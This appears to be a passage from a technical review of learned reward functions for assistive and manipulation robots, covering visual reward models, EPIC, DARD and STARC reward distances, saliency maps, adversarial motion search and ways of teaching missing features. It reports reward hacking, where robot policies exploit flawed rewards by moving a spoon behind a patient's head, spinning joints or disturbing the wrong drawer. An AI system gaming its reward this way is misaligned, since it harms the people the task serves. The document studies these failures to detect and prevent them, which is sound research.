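|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, original images | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, re-rendered | 0.19 | 0.27 | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, original images | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, re-rendered | 0.01 | 0.55 | 20% → 0% |

Success in the stacking task rose from 19% to 82% with the re-rendered reward. On the real arm, policies trained on this reward pulled the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original Robometer reward. Both sets of policies succeeded about equally often. Re-rendering the scene without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from moving things back.

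A simpler rule, which gave no reward if an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, failed badly in the drawer task. In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, the robot also moved another drawer more than 1 mm. Training with this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

### What carries over to contact with people

No one seems to have published a test of how a general-purpose visual reward model scores a robot that is touching someone. Hao and colleagues used an image-based reward for dressing, but it scored only that task.

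The closest evidence comes from safety monitoring. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tested whether three vision-language models could tell if a robot was clear of its surroundings, in collision with an object or a person, or about to collide. The best score was 56% on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and averages over the categories. The models recognised risks to people more easily than collisions with the scene. The study tested them as monitors rather than as reward models, but a model that often cannot tell contact from a near miss is unlikely to score contact well.

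One danger is clear without such tests, because images don't show how hard a robot presses. Suppose a washing robot succeeds gently in 15% of attempts, succeeds while pressing painfully hard in 5%, and fails in 80%. Both kinds of success look alike on video and score 0.64, while failures score 0.18. At κ = 0.2, the formula raises gentle washing to 54% of attempts and painful washing to 18%. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is general. The reward doesn't favour pressing hard, but painful washing becomes more than three times as common because it gets the same score as gentle washing.

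Visual reward models may score visibly wrong contact above the average attempt, but this is still a conjecture. Washing the left arm when the person asked for the right one resembles opening the wrong drawer, and a model that doesn't account for which drawer the instruction names might also fail to account for which arm. Unlike a drawer, though, a person may flinch or pull away, which could lower the score or be scored as cooperation.

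A developer could test this without risk to anyone by running the initial policy on a manikin and applying the same check, with labels from force sensors.

The re-rendering repair looks harder to transfer. It removes credit for moving something the instruction did not name, but it also removes the movement from the video. If a robot reaching for a cup shoved someone's arm aside, and the software put the arm back in the video before scoring, the reward model would score a video of a successful reach with no contact.

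## Testing a learned reward before the robot works with people

The learned reward that led a feeding robot to move a spoon behind a patient's head had ranked 97.6% of new comparisons correctly, so high accuracy is not enough to show that a reward is safe to optimise. Researchers have proposed several other tests, which compare the learned reward with the true one, look inside the network, stress-test the finished robot or use people's judgements. The evidence comes from mathematics, simulation, online judgements and virtual reality, not from robots touching people.

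Another way to test a learned reward is to train a simulated robot on it and watch what the robot does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, and point out that a good reward can fail the test if reinforcement learning never finds the good behaviour, while a bad reward can pass if the behaviour it ranks highest happens to be right. Suppose a person wants food placed in their open mouth, accepts a spoon that waits in front of closed lips, and hates a spoon that presses against them. If the learned reward ranks pressing above waiting, tests on a simulated patient whose mouth is always open will never expose the error.

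### The distance between two rewards

Gleave and colleagues' alternative, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares two rewards directly, without training a policy. Subtracting one from the other would not work, because rewards can differ everywhere and still lead to the same behaviour. Doubling a reward is one example. Another is *potential shaping*, which designers use to speed up learning:

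R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Action a takes the robot from state s to state s′, Φ is any score for states, and γ is a discount just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If Φ rises towards the mouth, the robot gets a bonus for approaching and loses it for retreating. Over a long trajectory, these bonuses and losses cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which the robot can't influence, so the best policy stays the same.

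EPIC removes both differences and then measures what is left:

1. Adjust each reward to C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + the average of [γ·R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ·R(S, A, S′)]. The capital letters stand for random actions and states. Any shaping term drops out of this expression.
2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the *coverage distribution*. Correlation ignores scale.
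3. Convert it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent rewards are at 0, unrelated ones at 0.71 and opposite ones at 1.

Computing the adjustment exactly requires every possible transition, which is feasible only in small environments (*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, 2025). For a robot arm, a designer has to estimate the adjustment from samples.

The choice of transitions matters a great deal. In the earlier spoon example, the true reward is −|d| and the learned reward is −d, where d is the distance in front of the mouth. Both depend only on where the spoon ends up, so step 1 just subtracts a constant from each.

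| Spoon positions compared | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 20, 10 and 0 cm in front | 1 | 0 |
| The same, plus 1 in 1,000 at 15 cm past the mouth | 0.996 | 0.04 |
| The same, plus 1 in 5 at 15 cm past the mouth | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| 30 and 15 cm in front, 0, 15 and 30 cm past | 0 | 0.71 |

The rewards are the same in every row, and the robot that optimises the learned one is equally dangerous.

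Gleave and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ [16·K·‖R‖ / (1 − γ)] · distance

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K has to be large enough that K times the coverage probability of any transition is at least the probability that an optimal policy, under either reward, makes it at any given time. If the robot moves behind the head a thousand times as often as the coverage data does, K is at least 1,000 and a small distance guarantees very little.

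They also built a reward, called "Mirage", to make their own measure fail. In a simulated maze, Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind a wall, where it is higher than at the goal. The table compares Mirage with a reward learned from preferences.

| | Learned from preferences | Mirage |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, random movements | 0.069 | 0.017 |
| Distance, expert movements | 0.100 | 0.00005 |
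| Distance, mixture of both | 0.057 | 0.397 |
| True return of the trained policy (−5.2 with the true reward) | −5.6 | −30.4 |

Random movements rarely got round the wall to the spot, and experts had no reason to go near it, so the Mirage reward looked better than one that worked. Testing on a mixture of random and expert movements was the only way that revealed the flaw. The space behind a patient's head is similar, because clumsy trajectories seldom reach it and competent ones never do.

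### Two distances for the same reward

Tien and colleagues measured the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards, first on the training data and then on the states and actions visited during reinforcement learning.

| Learned reward | Distance on training data | Distance on states visited by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding, noisy answers | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Feeding, perfect answers | 0.165 | 0.130 |
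| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Feeding, food hidden from the reward | 0.684 | 0.699 |
| Feeding, full information | 0.165 | 0.309 |

In the first two pairs of rows, a designer who looked only at the training data would have picked the wrong reward. The gaps between noisy and perfect answers are small, about 0.03, and the averages cover only three training runs, so I wouldn't rely much on them alone. The larger network is a clearer case, because a distance of 0.707 means that its reward had no correlation with the true one in the places the robot went.

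When the food was hidden, by contrast, the distance was already 0.684 on the training data. Those trajectories included plenty of spilled food, so the reward's inability to detect it showed up without any optimisation. EPIC can therefore catch a missing input early if the comparison data vary in that input.

For the other errors, the informative column requires a trained policy, which is affordable in simulation but gives up the saving that EPIC offers.

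The study's KL divergence estimate can be computed without the true reward, but noisy answers affected it inconsistently, which is another reason not to rely on it. Noise raised the estimate from 4.7 to 13.2 for feeding but lowered it from 7.4 to 6.7 for Reacher with the largest dataset.

### Leaving out impossible movements

EPIC's first step pairs states at random, so it evaluates the reward on transitions that no robot could make. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward was never trained on such transitions, so the values it assigns them are arbitrary.

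Their measure, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), keeps the same steps but draws the next states from a model of how the robot and its surroundings move. It therefore scores mostly transitions that could happen. On Reacher, with random movements as coverage, the two measures ranked two learned rewards in opposite orders:

| Reward learned from | EPIC distance | DARD distance | True return of the trained policy |
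|---|---|---|---|
| Reward values | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

DARD got the order right, but its values differed by only 0.014, even though one policy earned less than half as much as the other. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly on some robot tasks. When time steps are short and the reward changes smoothly, as with distance to a goal, nearby transitions all have almost the same reward and DARD picks up noise. Moving a spoon toward a mouth in small steps fits this description.

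STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances with stronger guarantees. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, remove shaping and scale, and also treat two rewards as equal if they give each action the same average reward and differ only in how they spread it over the action's possible outcomes. One version adjusts the reward to

c(R)(s, a, s′) = the average over next states S′ of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γ·V(S′)]

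where V(s) is the total reward that some fixed policy, such as random movement, would collect from s onwards. The method then divides the result by its own size and measures the distance d between the two adjusted rewards.

Training can move a robot to a policy that the learned reward ranks at least as high as the old one but that earns less true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that the largest such loss, as a share of the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies, lies between L·d and U·d. Here d is their measure of the distance between the learned and true rewards, and L and U are fixed for a given environment. EPIC, another distance measure, has no such lower bound, so a large EPIC distance between two rewards could still be harmless. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions.

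Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding STARC distance. Distance was harder to estimate in Reacher, where movement is continuous. The estimated distance from the true reward to a shaped copy of it was 0.90, when it should have been zero. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for a reversed one. These estimates rank the rewards correctly, but a designer could not use their scale to set a pass mark.

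All three distances require a true reward for comparison, which nobody has outside a simulator. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data and trusting the largest group of rewards that agree. This should help against random errors. But if none of the datasets shows a spoon behind the head, the rewards may well agree and all be wrong.

### Which inputs raise the score

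A *gradient saliency map* shows how much the reward would change if each input rose slightly. To make one, Tien and colleagues fed a trajectory from the trained policy into the reward network, with its parameters fixed, and calculated ∂R/∂x for every input x at every time step. A second map showed how widely each input varied during the trajectory.

The two maps explained why the Reacher arm spun. The reward rose only slightly with the speed of each joint, but those speeds covered a very large range, so spinning could still add a lot of reward. To use invented numbers, a slope of 0.1 over a range of 50 adds 5 points, while a slope of 1 over a distance of 0.4 adds 0.4. The gradients also showed that the reward increased with the hand's distance from the target along one axis, and with the turning force at one joint, which the true reward penalises.

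In the feeding task, the learned reward's gradient with respect to the signed distance to the mouth hardly changed during the trajectory. With a correct reward, this gradient would change sign as the spoon passes the mouth. A designer can therefore test for a feature in the wrong form by moving a virtual spoon past a virtual head and checking for the sign change, before the error appears on a robot.

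The scratching gradients were also nearly constant over time, although the gradient for moving the tool should appear and disappear with contact. This supports the suspicion that the network had learned only simple patterns.

Checking a gradient map requires knowing what it should look like, which is reasonable for 30 labelled inputs but much harder for a camera image. A feature missing from the inputs has no gradient, so it can't appear on the map, but a strong gradient for an irrelevant joint angle may suggest that the network is compensating for a missing feature.

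### Searching for movements that break the robot

The person can also take the robot into unfamiliar states, by leaning forward or stretching out an arm. He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, automated the search for such movements. An unrestricted search would mostly find absurd ones, so their method, RIGID, trains a simulated person to maximise

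−R(robot, person) − λ·D(new motion, ordinary motion)

The first term rewards the person for making the robot do badly. D measures how much the motion differs from ordinary motion, using a classifier trained on 40 trajectories, or ten minutes of interaction. At λ = 0 the person is purely hostile, and as λ grows they move more normally. Repeating the search with many values of λ gives a curve of the worst results found at each level of naturalness, and a smaller area under this curve means a more robust robot.

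The only task was scratching an itch in Assistive Gym. The itch was at one of two points, and the robot was not told where. The ordinary policy succeeded nearly every time with the simulated person it had trained with. RIGID still found many failures in the middle of the naturalness scale, including some where the arm hit the person's head.

| How the robot's policy was trained | Area under the curve | Success with ordinary motion |
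|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 0.630 | 100% |
| With three simulated people | 0.584 | 83% |
| With varied itch positions and a learned summary of the person's behaviour | 0.668 | 95% |
| Standard, then further training on failures from RIGID | 0.473 | 100% |

He and colleagues write that the existing methods in the second and third rows improved robustness, but the third row's area is larger than the standard policy's. The last row has the most useful result, since the robot became more robust without losing ordinary performance.

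Eight novices then used the robot in virtual reality, and one of the researchers deliberately tried to make it fail. RIGID had found worse failures than any of them produced at the same level of naturalness. The researcher reported that simply extending an arm sent one policy into an unstable rotation. However, "natural" here means similar to the simulated person. Someone with spasms or a tremor might move in ways the classifier labels unnatural, and those may be the movements that matter most. The classifier also evaluates each moment separately, so it cannot judge a sudden jerk. A full curve took 54 training runs and 648 hours of processor-core time.

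These failures are policy errors, because the handwritten reward used to both train and score the robot gave them low scores. He and colleagues first had to repair that reward, because the simulator's scratching reward did not fully penalise swinging the arm or touching the wrong part of the body. If the reward used in the search omits painful pressure, the search will not target it.

A designer could adapt the method to a learned reward by searching for motions that the reward scores highly but that do badly on a separate measure, such as contact force. The designer could then use the learned reward to score each failure and a safer alternative, which would show whether the reward or the policy is at fault.

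### A driving test for rewards

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, propose a short set of test questions that any robot could answer. A robot passes if and only if its policy is optimal under the person's reward from every starting state. An approximate version allows the policy's value to fall short of optimal by up to ε.

The questions work because each correct choice puts a limit on the weights. In the coffee example, path A is 0.2 higher above the table than path B and 0.4 further from the person, and otherwise the same. A robot that ranks A first must have weights that satisfy

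0.2·(weight on height) + 0.4·(weight on distance to the person) > 0

With a weight of −1 on height, any weight above 0.5 on distance to the person passes, and a weight of zero fails. The true weight is 3, but the robot doesn't have to match it because the test checks behaviour. Many inequalities of this kind are redundant, and a tester needs only the rest.

Brown and colleagues prove that an efficient exact test exists if the robot always acts optimally under its own reward and that reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the person's. The tester can ask for the weights, for rewards or long-run values in particular states, or for preferences between trajectories. Watching the robot's actions is not enough for an exact answer, because a robot whose reward is zero everywhere is indifferent to everything and might behave perfectly during the test by chance. They also show that if the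 tester carefully designs the test environments, two can cover an infinite family of others.

Assuming shared features means assuming that no feature is missing, and a neural network's outputs on a few test cases don't determine its outputs on the rest. Testing a few cases is still useful without the guarantee. A designer could show a washing robot's reward model two motions that differ only in how hard the robot presses. If the scores are equal, the model has no way to account for pressure, but the designer has to think of testing pressure to discover this.

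### Comparing the reward's ranking with a person's

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, need neither a true reward nor shared features. Their *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* measures how well a reward's ranking of trajectories matches a person's:

σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)·(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of trajectory pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The result runs from −1 to 1. Scaling the reward doesn't change it, and neither does potential shaping if the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

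Their example is a car that can drive safely (10 points), stay parked (0), crash (−50), or take a gamble with a 90% chance of driving safely and a 10% chance of crashing. The gamble is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, which gives σ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The one disagreement could get someone hurt, but σ weights all pairs equally. The reward would rank staying parked above the gamble only if a crash scored below −90.

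When there are no ties, the coefficient equals twice the ranking accuracy minus 1. The feeding reward's accuracy of 97.6% would therefore give a coefficient of about 0.95, even though the robot failed in 40% of trials. The coefficient's usefulness therefore depends on which trajectories people rank. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using qualitatively different trajectories, and generated theirs with agents partly trained on different rewards. This method could produce trajectories that put the spoon behind the head, which adding random errors to an expert's behavior seldom would. In their small test environment, 12 well-chosen trajectories gave results that correlated strongly with those from 1,200.

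They also tested whether the number helps designers. Eleven people with reinforcement learning experience repeatedly chose between two reward functions for an agent that looks for food and water on a 4 × 4 grid.

| Information given | Chose the better reward | Workload (1–7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 | 661 s |
| Plus the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 | 334 s |
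| Plus the coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 | 393 s |

The differences in time were not significant after correction for multiple tests, and they do not include the time needed to rank the trajectories. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own score, so the study shows that the coefficient helps people match a known standard. It does not show whether a patient's ranking would be as clean.

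*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) keeps the formula and extends its use from tuning rewards to learning them. A designer who trains a reward to raise the coefficient would need to test the reward on trajectories not used in training. The CriticHack check on visual reward models, also from 2026, starts from failures that the untrained policy already produces.

### What each test needs and can find

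| Test | What it needs | Feature errors it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new comparisons | Labelled pairs of trajectories | Large errors on familiar behaviour | Distractors and wrong forms that fit all the data |
| Training a policy and watching it | A simulator and a trusted measure of success | Any error that this policy exploits | Errors that appear only with another person or robot; may blame the reward for a policy error |
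| EPIC, DARD and STARC | The true reward or a good substitute, and varied transitions; DARD and STARC also need a model or samples of the robot's movement | Any error that changes the reward in the states compared | Errors elsewhere, and which feature is to blame |
| Saliency maps | Access to the network, and inputs a person can interpret | Distractors and wrong forms | Missing features |
| Search for damaging human motion | A simulated person, a trusted reward and a lot of computing | None directly, unless the learned reward also scores the failures | Harm that the trusted reward omits; movements unlike the simulated person's |
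| Value alignment verification | Shared features, a weighted sum and a robot that acts optimally | Wrong or underspecified weights | Missing features and wrong forms |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | A person's ranking of varied trajectories | Any error that reverses or ties a ranked pair, including a missing feature | Behaviour nobody ranked, and how serious each disagreement is |
| CriticHack check | Labelled failures of the initial policy | Distractors and missing features that give a known failure a high score | Failures nobody labelled, or that appear only during training |

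## Correcting the reward by teaching and asking about features

After finding that a reward is wrong, someone still has to teach the robot a missing feature, say more about an underspecified one, or help it rule out a distractor. In some of the studies below, people guided real robot arms by hand, and in others they moved simulated arms or answered questions about them. None of the studies involved a robot feeding, washing or dressing a person.

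### Teaching a missing feature

When the robot's features cannot explain a push, which a low estimate of β may reveal, the robot can ask the person to teach it the missing feature instead of demonstrating the whole task again. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), the person does this with *feature traces*, which are short movements that start where the feature is strong and end where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, someone holds the arm above the laptop and draws it away until they are comfortable with the distance, then repeats this from other heights and in other directions.

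The person only has to keep the feature decreasing as they move, so that every state in the trace has more of the feature than every later state. They don't have to assign numerical values, which people do unreliably. Traces in the experiments averaged 39 states, and a trace of that length gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 ordered pairs, so ten such traces give 7,410.

A small neural network φ learns the feature from these pairs. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to a feature instead of a reward:

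P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))]

Training raises this probability for every ordered pair. On its own, that would allow one trace to run from 1 down to 0.5 and another from 0.5 down to 0. Training therefore also pushes the starting points of all the traces towards one shared value and the end points towards another. For each pair of starts or ends it minimises

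−ln P(s has more than s′) − ln P(s′ has more than s)

This sum is smallest, at 1.39, when the two values are equal, and rises to 1.63 when they differ by 1.

The robot adds the new feature to the reward with a weight of zero. It then applies the usual update to the earlier push that its existing features could not explain, adjusting only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. In the earlier coffee example, a push away from someone's face wrongly taught the robot to carry the cup high. Suppose the person now teaches it closeness to the face, defined as 1 minus the distance feature. The push lowered closeness from 0.80 to 0.40 and raised height by only 0.20. With α = 10, the weight on closeness moves from 0 to −4, and the weight on height stays at −1.

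| | Low path, far from the face | High path, close to the face |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the face | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Learned reward without the new feature | −0.08 | **0.52** |
| Learned reward with the new feature | **−2.30** | −4.90 |

The robot now takes the low path. The true weight on closeness is −3, so the robot avoids the face slightly more than it needs to, but it ranks the two paths correctly.

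Bobu and colleagues first tested the method with traces that an expert recorded on a real seven-joint arm. They compared the learned features with the true ones at 10,000 points across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. The method learned most features well, including closeness to a laptop and a rule that the arm should keep farther from a person's front than from their side. It learned only a rough version of a feature that penalised passing between two objects. There was also a distractor problem within the features themselves. When the network received both positions and orientations, it picked up accidental links between them, so the researchers gave it one or the other.

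A further experiment compared two ways of learning a reward with one unknown feature. One used ten traces and a correction. The other used ten full demonstrations to train a network that took the known features and the raw positions as input. The reward learned from traces was closer to the true one at every amount of data, and it led to better paths. The network trained on demonstrations did not improve steadily as demonstrations were added, even though each demonstration contained more states than a trace.

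Twelve people without experience of the method also gave traces. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a cursor, and several found the interface frustrating. The features they taught were much better than random and not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.096), though with 12 people a moderate difference could easily go undetected. All had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach and showed them what it looked like. Someone who has just pushed a spoon away has to work out the feature without that help. It may be as vague as comfort, which the paper gives as an example of a feature people might not know how to teach.

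A year later, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, let a person teach every feature from scratch before giving any demonstrations. Teaching the features first usually worked better than learning from demonstrations alone, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

To start a trace, the person has to put the arm where the feature is strongest, which is often where they don't want it. This is a problem for a robot that touches people. An empty cup makes the trace harmless for coffee, but a trace for painful pressure would start with pain. The method also allows a trace to start partway, with the person rating how strong the feature is there, so someone could begin at mild discomfort and rate it 30%. The network would then have to extrapolate to the higher pressures, which matter most. The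 robot would also need a force sensor, because traces can only teach a feature that its inputs contain.

### Learning without preset features

Mehta and Losey's network learns a reward directly from the robot's state, so people don't have to teach it features separately. It learns to score each demonstration or correction above slightly distorted copies of it, and each correction above the movement the robot had planned. Its training objective adds together terms for demonstrations, corrections and preferences, so people can give whichever kinds of feedback they like.

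The robot trains three such networks and averages their scores. When it asks for a preference, it looks for two paths where each network is confident about which ranks higher but the networks disagree. A planner then finds the highest-scoring path between a fixed start and goal.

In a user study, 15 people taught a real robot arm to carry a cup low over a table, to keep away from the user, or to scoop and pour. Each person taught one task, giving two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences. In the task of keeping away from the user, the arm's final path had lower regret than with any of three rival methods. In the other two tasks, its regret was lower than with two of the three. Participants also thought the arm had learned the task better, but they did not find it significantly easier to teach.

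Another experiment compared the network with feature traces. Ten simulated people taught a real arm three tasks, each with two relevant features, one of which was distance to the goal. The baseline was a third method that assumed its features were complete.

| Features the robot had at the start | Regret of the network without preset features |
|---|---|
| Both | Similar to both alternatives on one task, higher than with feature traces on the other two |
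| Distance to the goal only | Lower than with feature traces on all three tasks |
| Neither | Lower than both alternatives on all three tasks |

The trace-based method did worse even though it received ten traces per missing feature in addition to the 20 inputs that every method got.

This seems to contradict the earlier finding that teaching features separately works better than a single network, but the two studies used different networks and measures. Bobu and colleagues compared their method with a network that learned only from demonstrations, while Mehta and Losey's network also learns from corrections and distorted copies of them. Regret depends on the path the robot finally chooses, whereas Bobu and colleagues also checked the reward across the arm's whole reach. A network could have low regret if it was accurate near the paths it was taught but poor elsewhere. Accuracy far from those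 paths is still worth having, because feeding robots moved into places the training data didn't cover.

Having the right features helps, but trusting an incomplete list does harm. In another test by Mehta and Losey, 500 simulated people each gave one demonstration and answered ten preference questions. A method that used a weighted sum of features did best when it had all three relevant ones. With one missing, it got worse as people answered more questions, because it attributed their answers to the two features it had.

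The network does not distinguish dangerous mistakes from harmless ones. Mehta and Losey note that they can't guarantee the robot will learn behaviour that is safe around people unless a designer adds limits on speed or workspace.

### Finding the features a lesson neglected

In May 2026, Merker and colleagues proposed a way to find underspecified features, where the robot can't tell whether a person was indifferent to the feature or wasn't paying attention to it. The method relies on people being more consistent about the features they attend to. If the distance to a laptop is nearly the same in ten demonstrations and the distance to a person varies widely, the distance to the person may be underspecified.

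The same spread might be large for one feature and ordinary for another. The robot therefore simulates demonstrators who attend to each possible combination of features, and records how much each feature varies when they attend to it and when they ignore it. It then compares the real spreads with the simulated ones and picks the most probable set of neglected features.

In an invented example with four features, the spread in distance to the person is six times as likely if the teacher ignored that feature as if they attended to it. Each of the other three spreads is four times as likely if the teacher attended to the feature. If all 16 combinations were equally likely beforehand, the most probable one is that the teacher neglected only the distance to the person, with a probability of 6/7 × (4/5)³, or 44%. The robot acts on that combination, even though there is a 56% chance that it is wrong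 about at least one feature. The calculation also assumes that the features are independent, but in practice moving an arm away from a laptop often changes its distance to the person too.

Features that don't matter will also vary widely, and asking about all of them would waste the person's time. A language model therefore first removes features that a typical person would consider unnecessary for the task, and it is instructed to remove doubtful ones too. This is sensible for an apple on the table but riskier in personal care, where someone with a sore shoulder may care about a feature that a typical person would not, and the robot would never ask about it.

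The robot next names the suspect feature, says that it is uncertain how to handle it, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. It also gives the two sets of demonstrations different rationality coefficients:

| | Neglected feature | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstrations | Low β | High β |
| New demonstrations | High β | Low β |

When β is low, the robot infers little from a feature in that set. People who concentrate on one thing become less careful about the rest, so without this adjustment the robot would take their new carelessness about the laptop as a sign that the laptop never mattered.

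### Twelve people and a real arm

Merker and colleagues tested this in the 12-person study mentioned earlier. Participants gave three new demonstrations per task after a plain request, after watching the robot perform the task with its current reward, or after hearing which feature the robot was unsure about. The researchers combined the new demonstrations with the same initial ones each time and measured how much the quality of the resulting behaviour changed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

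| What the person got before demonstrating | Average change |
|---|---|
| A plain request | −0.018 |
| A view of the robot's current behaviour | −0.016 |
| The name of the uncertain feature | +0.021 |

The differences between the explanation condition and the other two were statistically significant, but the gain was small and came largely from the reweighting. When the researchers gave the demonstrations that followed an explanation the same coefficients as the others, the change was −0.017, about as bad as no guidance. When they reweighted the data in all three conditions, the explanation no longer had a significant advantage.

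The explanation still has some use, because a robot can justifiably assume that someone focused on the distance to the laptop only if it asked them to. Most participants reported focusing on what the robot asked about after an explanation, while those who watched the robot often misjudged what it had failed to learn. The explanation also changed how participants moved. When the robot asked about distance to people, the spread in distance to the laptop was 3.4 times as large as after a plain request.

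However, the study was designed so that every explanation named the correct feature. It therefore tested how people respond to a correct diagnosis, not whether the robot can diagnose a real person's demonstrations. If the robot named the wrong feature, the person would put effort into teaching that feature, and the robot would discount what it had learned correctly.

A feature's name can also be ambiguous. Some participants took "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved closer than they had without the prompt. Others kept the arm as far away as they could. A robot that asks a patient about "distance to your face" could get the same two responses, which would require different rewards. Merker and colleagues suggest showing the intended behaviour alongside the name.

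Explanations did not significantly reduce workload, since people still had to move the same arm the same number of times. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred the plain request.

### Asking questions instead of repeating the lesson

Asking for more demonstrations puts the work back on someone who has already had trouble giving them. In October 2026, Merker and colleagues replaced the extra demonstrations with preference questions, each showing two simulated motions. The robot uses the same diagnosis to decide what to keep from the first lesson:

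- For a feature that the person taught well, it keeps its estimate of the weight and its confidence in that estimate.
- For a neglected feature, it discards the estimate and treats all weights as equally plausible.
- For an irrelevant feature, it assumes a weight near zero.

It then picks the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected feature, so the two motions tend to differ in that feature.

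In the coffee example, how much the robot learns depends on which paths it asks about. Suppose it considers weights of 3 and 0 on distance to the person equally likely. The two original paths differ in distance by 0.4 and also in height. At β = 1, the expected information in the answer is 0.06 bits, where 1 bit would determine the weight. If the paths instead differ only in distance, by 0.8, the expected information is 0.16 bits, nearly three times as much.

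In simulations with a coffee cup and with a sharp utensil, this method outperformed standard preference learning by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the utensil task, when the first lesson had left out both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

If the robot wrongly flags a feature that the person taught well, it discards a good estimate and starts again with an average weight of zero. In the simulations, the robot then behaved worse until it had enough answers to replace the lost information. In a real kitchen, a robot that wrongly flagged distance to people would act for a while as if that distance didn't matter. It seems safer to use the reset estimate only for choosing questions, and to move the arm using the old estimate or a cautious default.

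Asking people to focus on one feature can also distort the weights on the others. When only one feature was underspecified, the simulated robot's performance peaked after a few questions and then fell. The method limits the overall size of the weights, so the others had to shrink as the weight on distance to the person grew, and the answers gave no information about how to balance them. A robot that keeps asking only about distance may end up putting too little weight on keeping the cup upright.

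### A second study, and a knife

Twelve other people answered ten questions per task about the simulated coffee robot. A simulated teacher gave the demonstrations in their place and neglected either the laptop or the person. The robot again had the correct diagnosis. The revised starting estimates and the explanation that came with the questions each helped significantly, and using both worked best.

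This time the explanations reduced workload, from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale, and made the questions easier to answer. Answering questions was far less physically demanding than guiding the arm by hand. But participants did not significantly prefer the explanations. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing all of them.

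Merker and colleagues also had a real arm carry a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat to avoid. They did all the learning in simulation and ran only the highest-scoring paths on the arm. When the lesson had neglected distance to the cat, the knife passed much closer to the cat after ten standard questions than after ten targeted ones.

Even with better questions, people's answers can correct only a feature's weight, not how the feature is defined. In the kitchen, the robot measured its distance to the centre of the stove, so it could pass near the edge and still record a comfortable distance. Distance to the centre of a person's body would have the same flaw when the person stretches out an arm.

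### Using a reason to rule out a distractor

Hwang and colleagues have the person give a short reason for each choice, such as "the cube is larger", to rule out distractors. Their method, ReCouPLe, is designed to attribute the choice to that reason.

A fixed language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, ψ, which defines a direction. A trainable network turns the robot's trajectory into a list of the same length, φ. The method splits φ into a part along the reason's direction and a remainder:

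part along the reason = [(φ·ψ) / (ψ·ψ)] · ψ

remainder = φ − part along the reason

Each part contributes to the reward according to how well it matches θ, the list of numbers that represents the task description. During training, the reason's contribution alone has to predict which trajectory the person chose. In the stricter of two versions, the remainder must contribute equally to both trajectories, so it can't decide the choice. A third term limits the share of the reward that comes from the reason, because the network could otherwise move everything into that part.

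The split does not tell the network what "larger" looks like. If the large cube is always red, the network could store redness along the direction for "larger" and still predict every choice. The training data prevented this by including several tasks. The large cube was red in some and blue in others, while the reason stayed the same, so only size could explain all the choices. The results of the picking test with camera images and swapped colours fit this account:

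| Training data | Choices only | Choices and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks | 17% | 71% |
| Four tasks | 53% | 96% |

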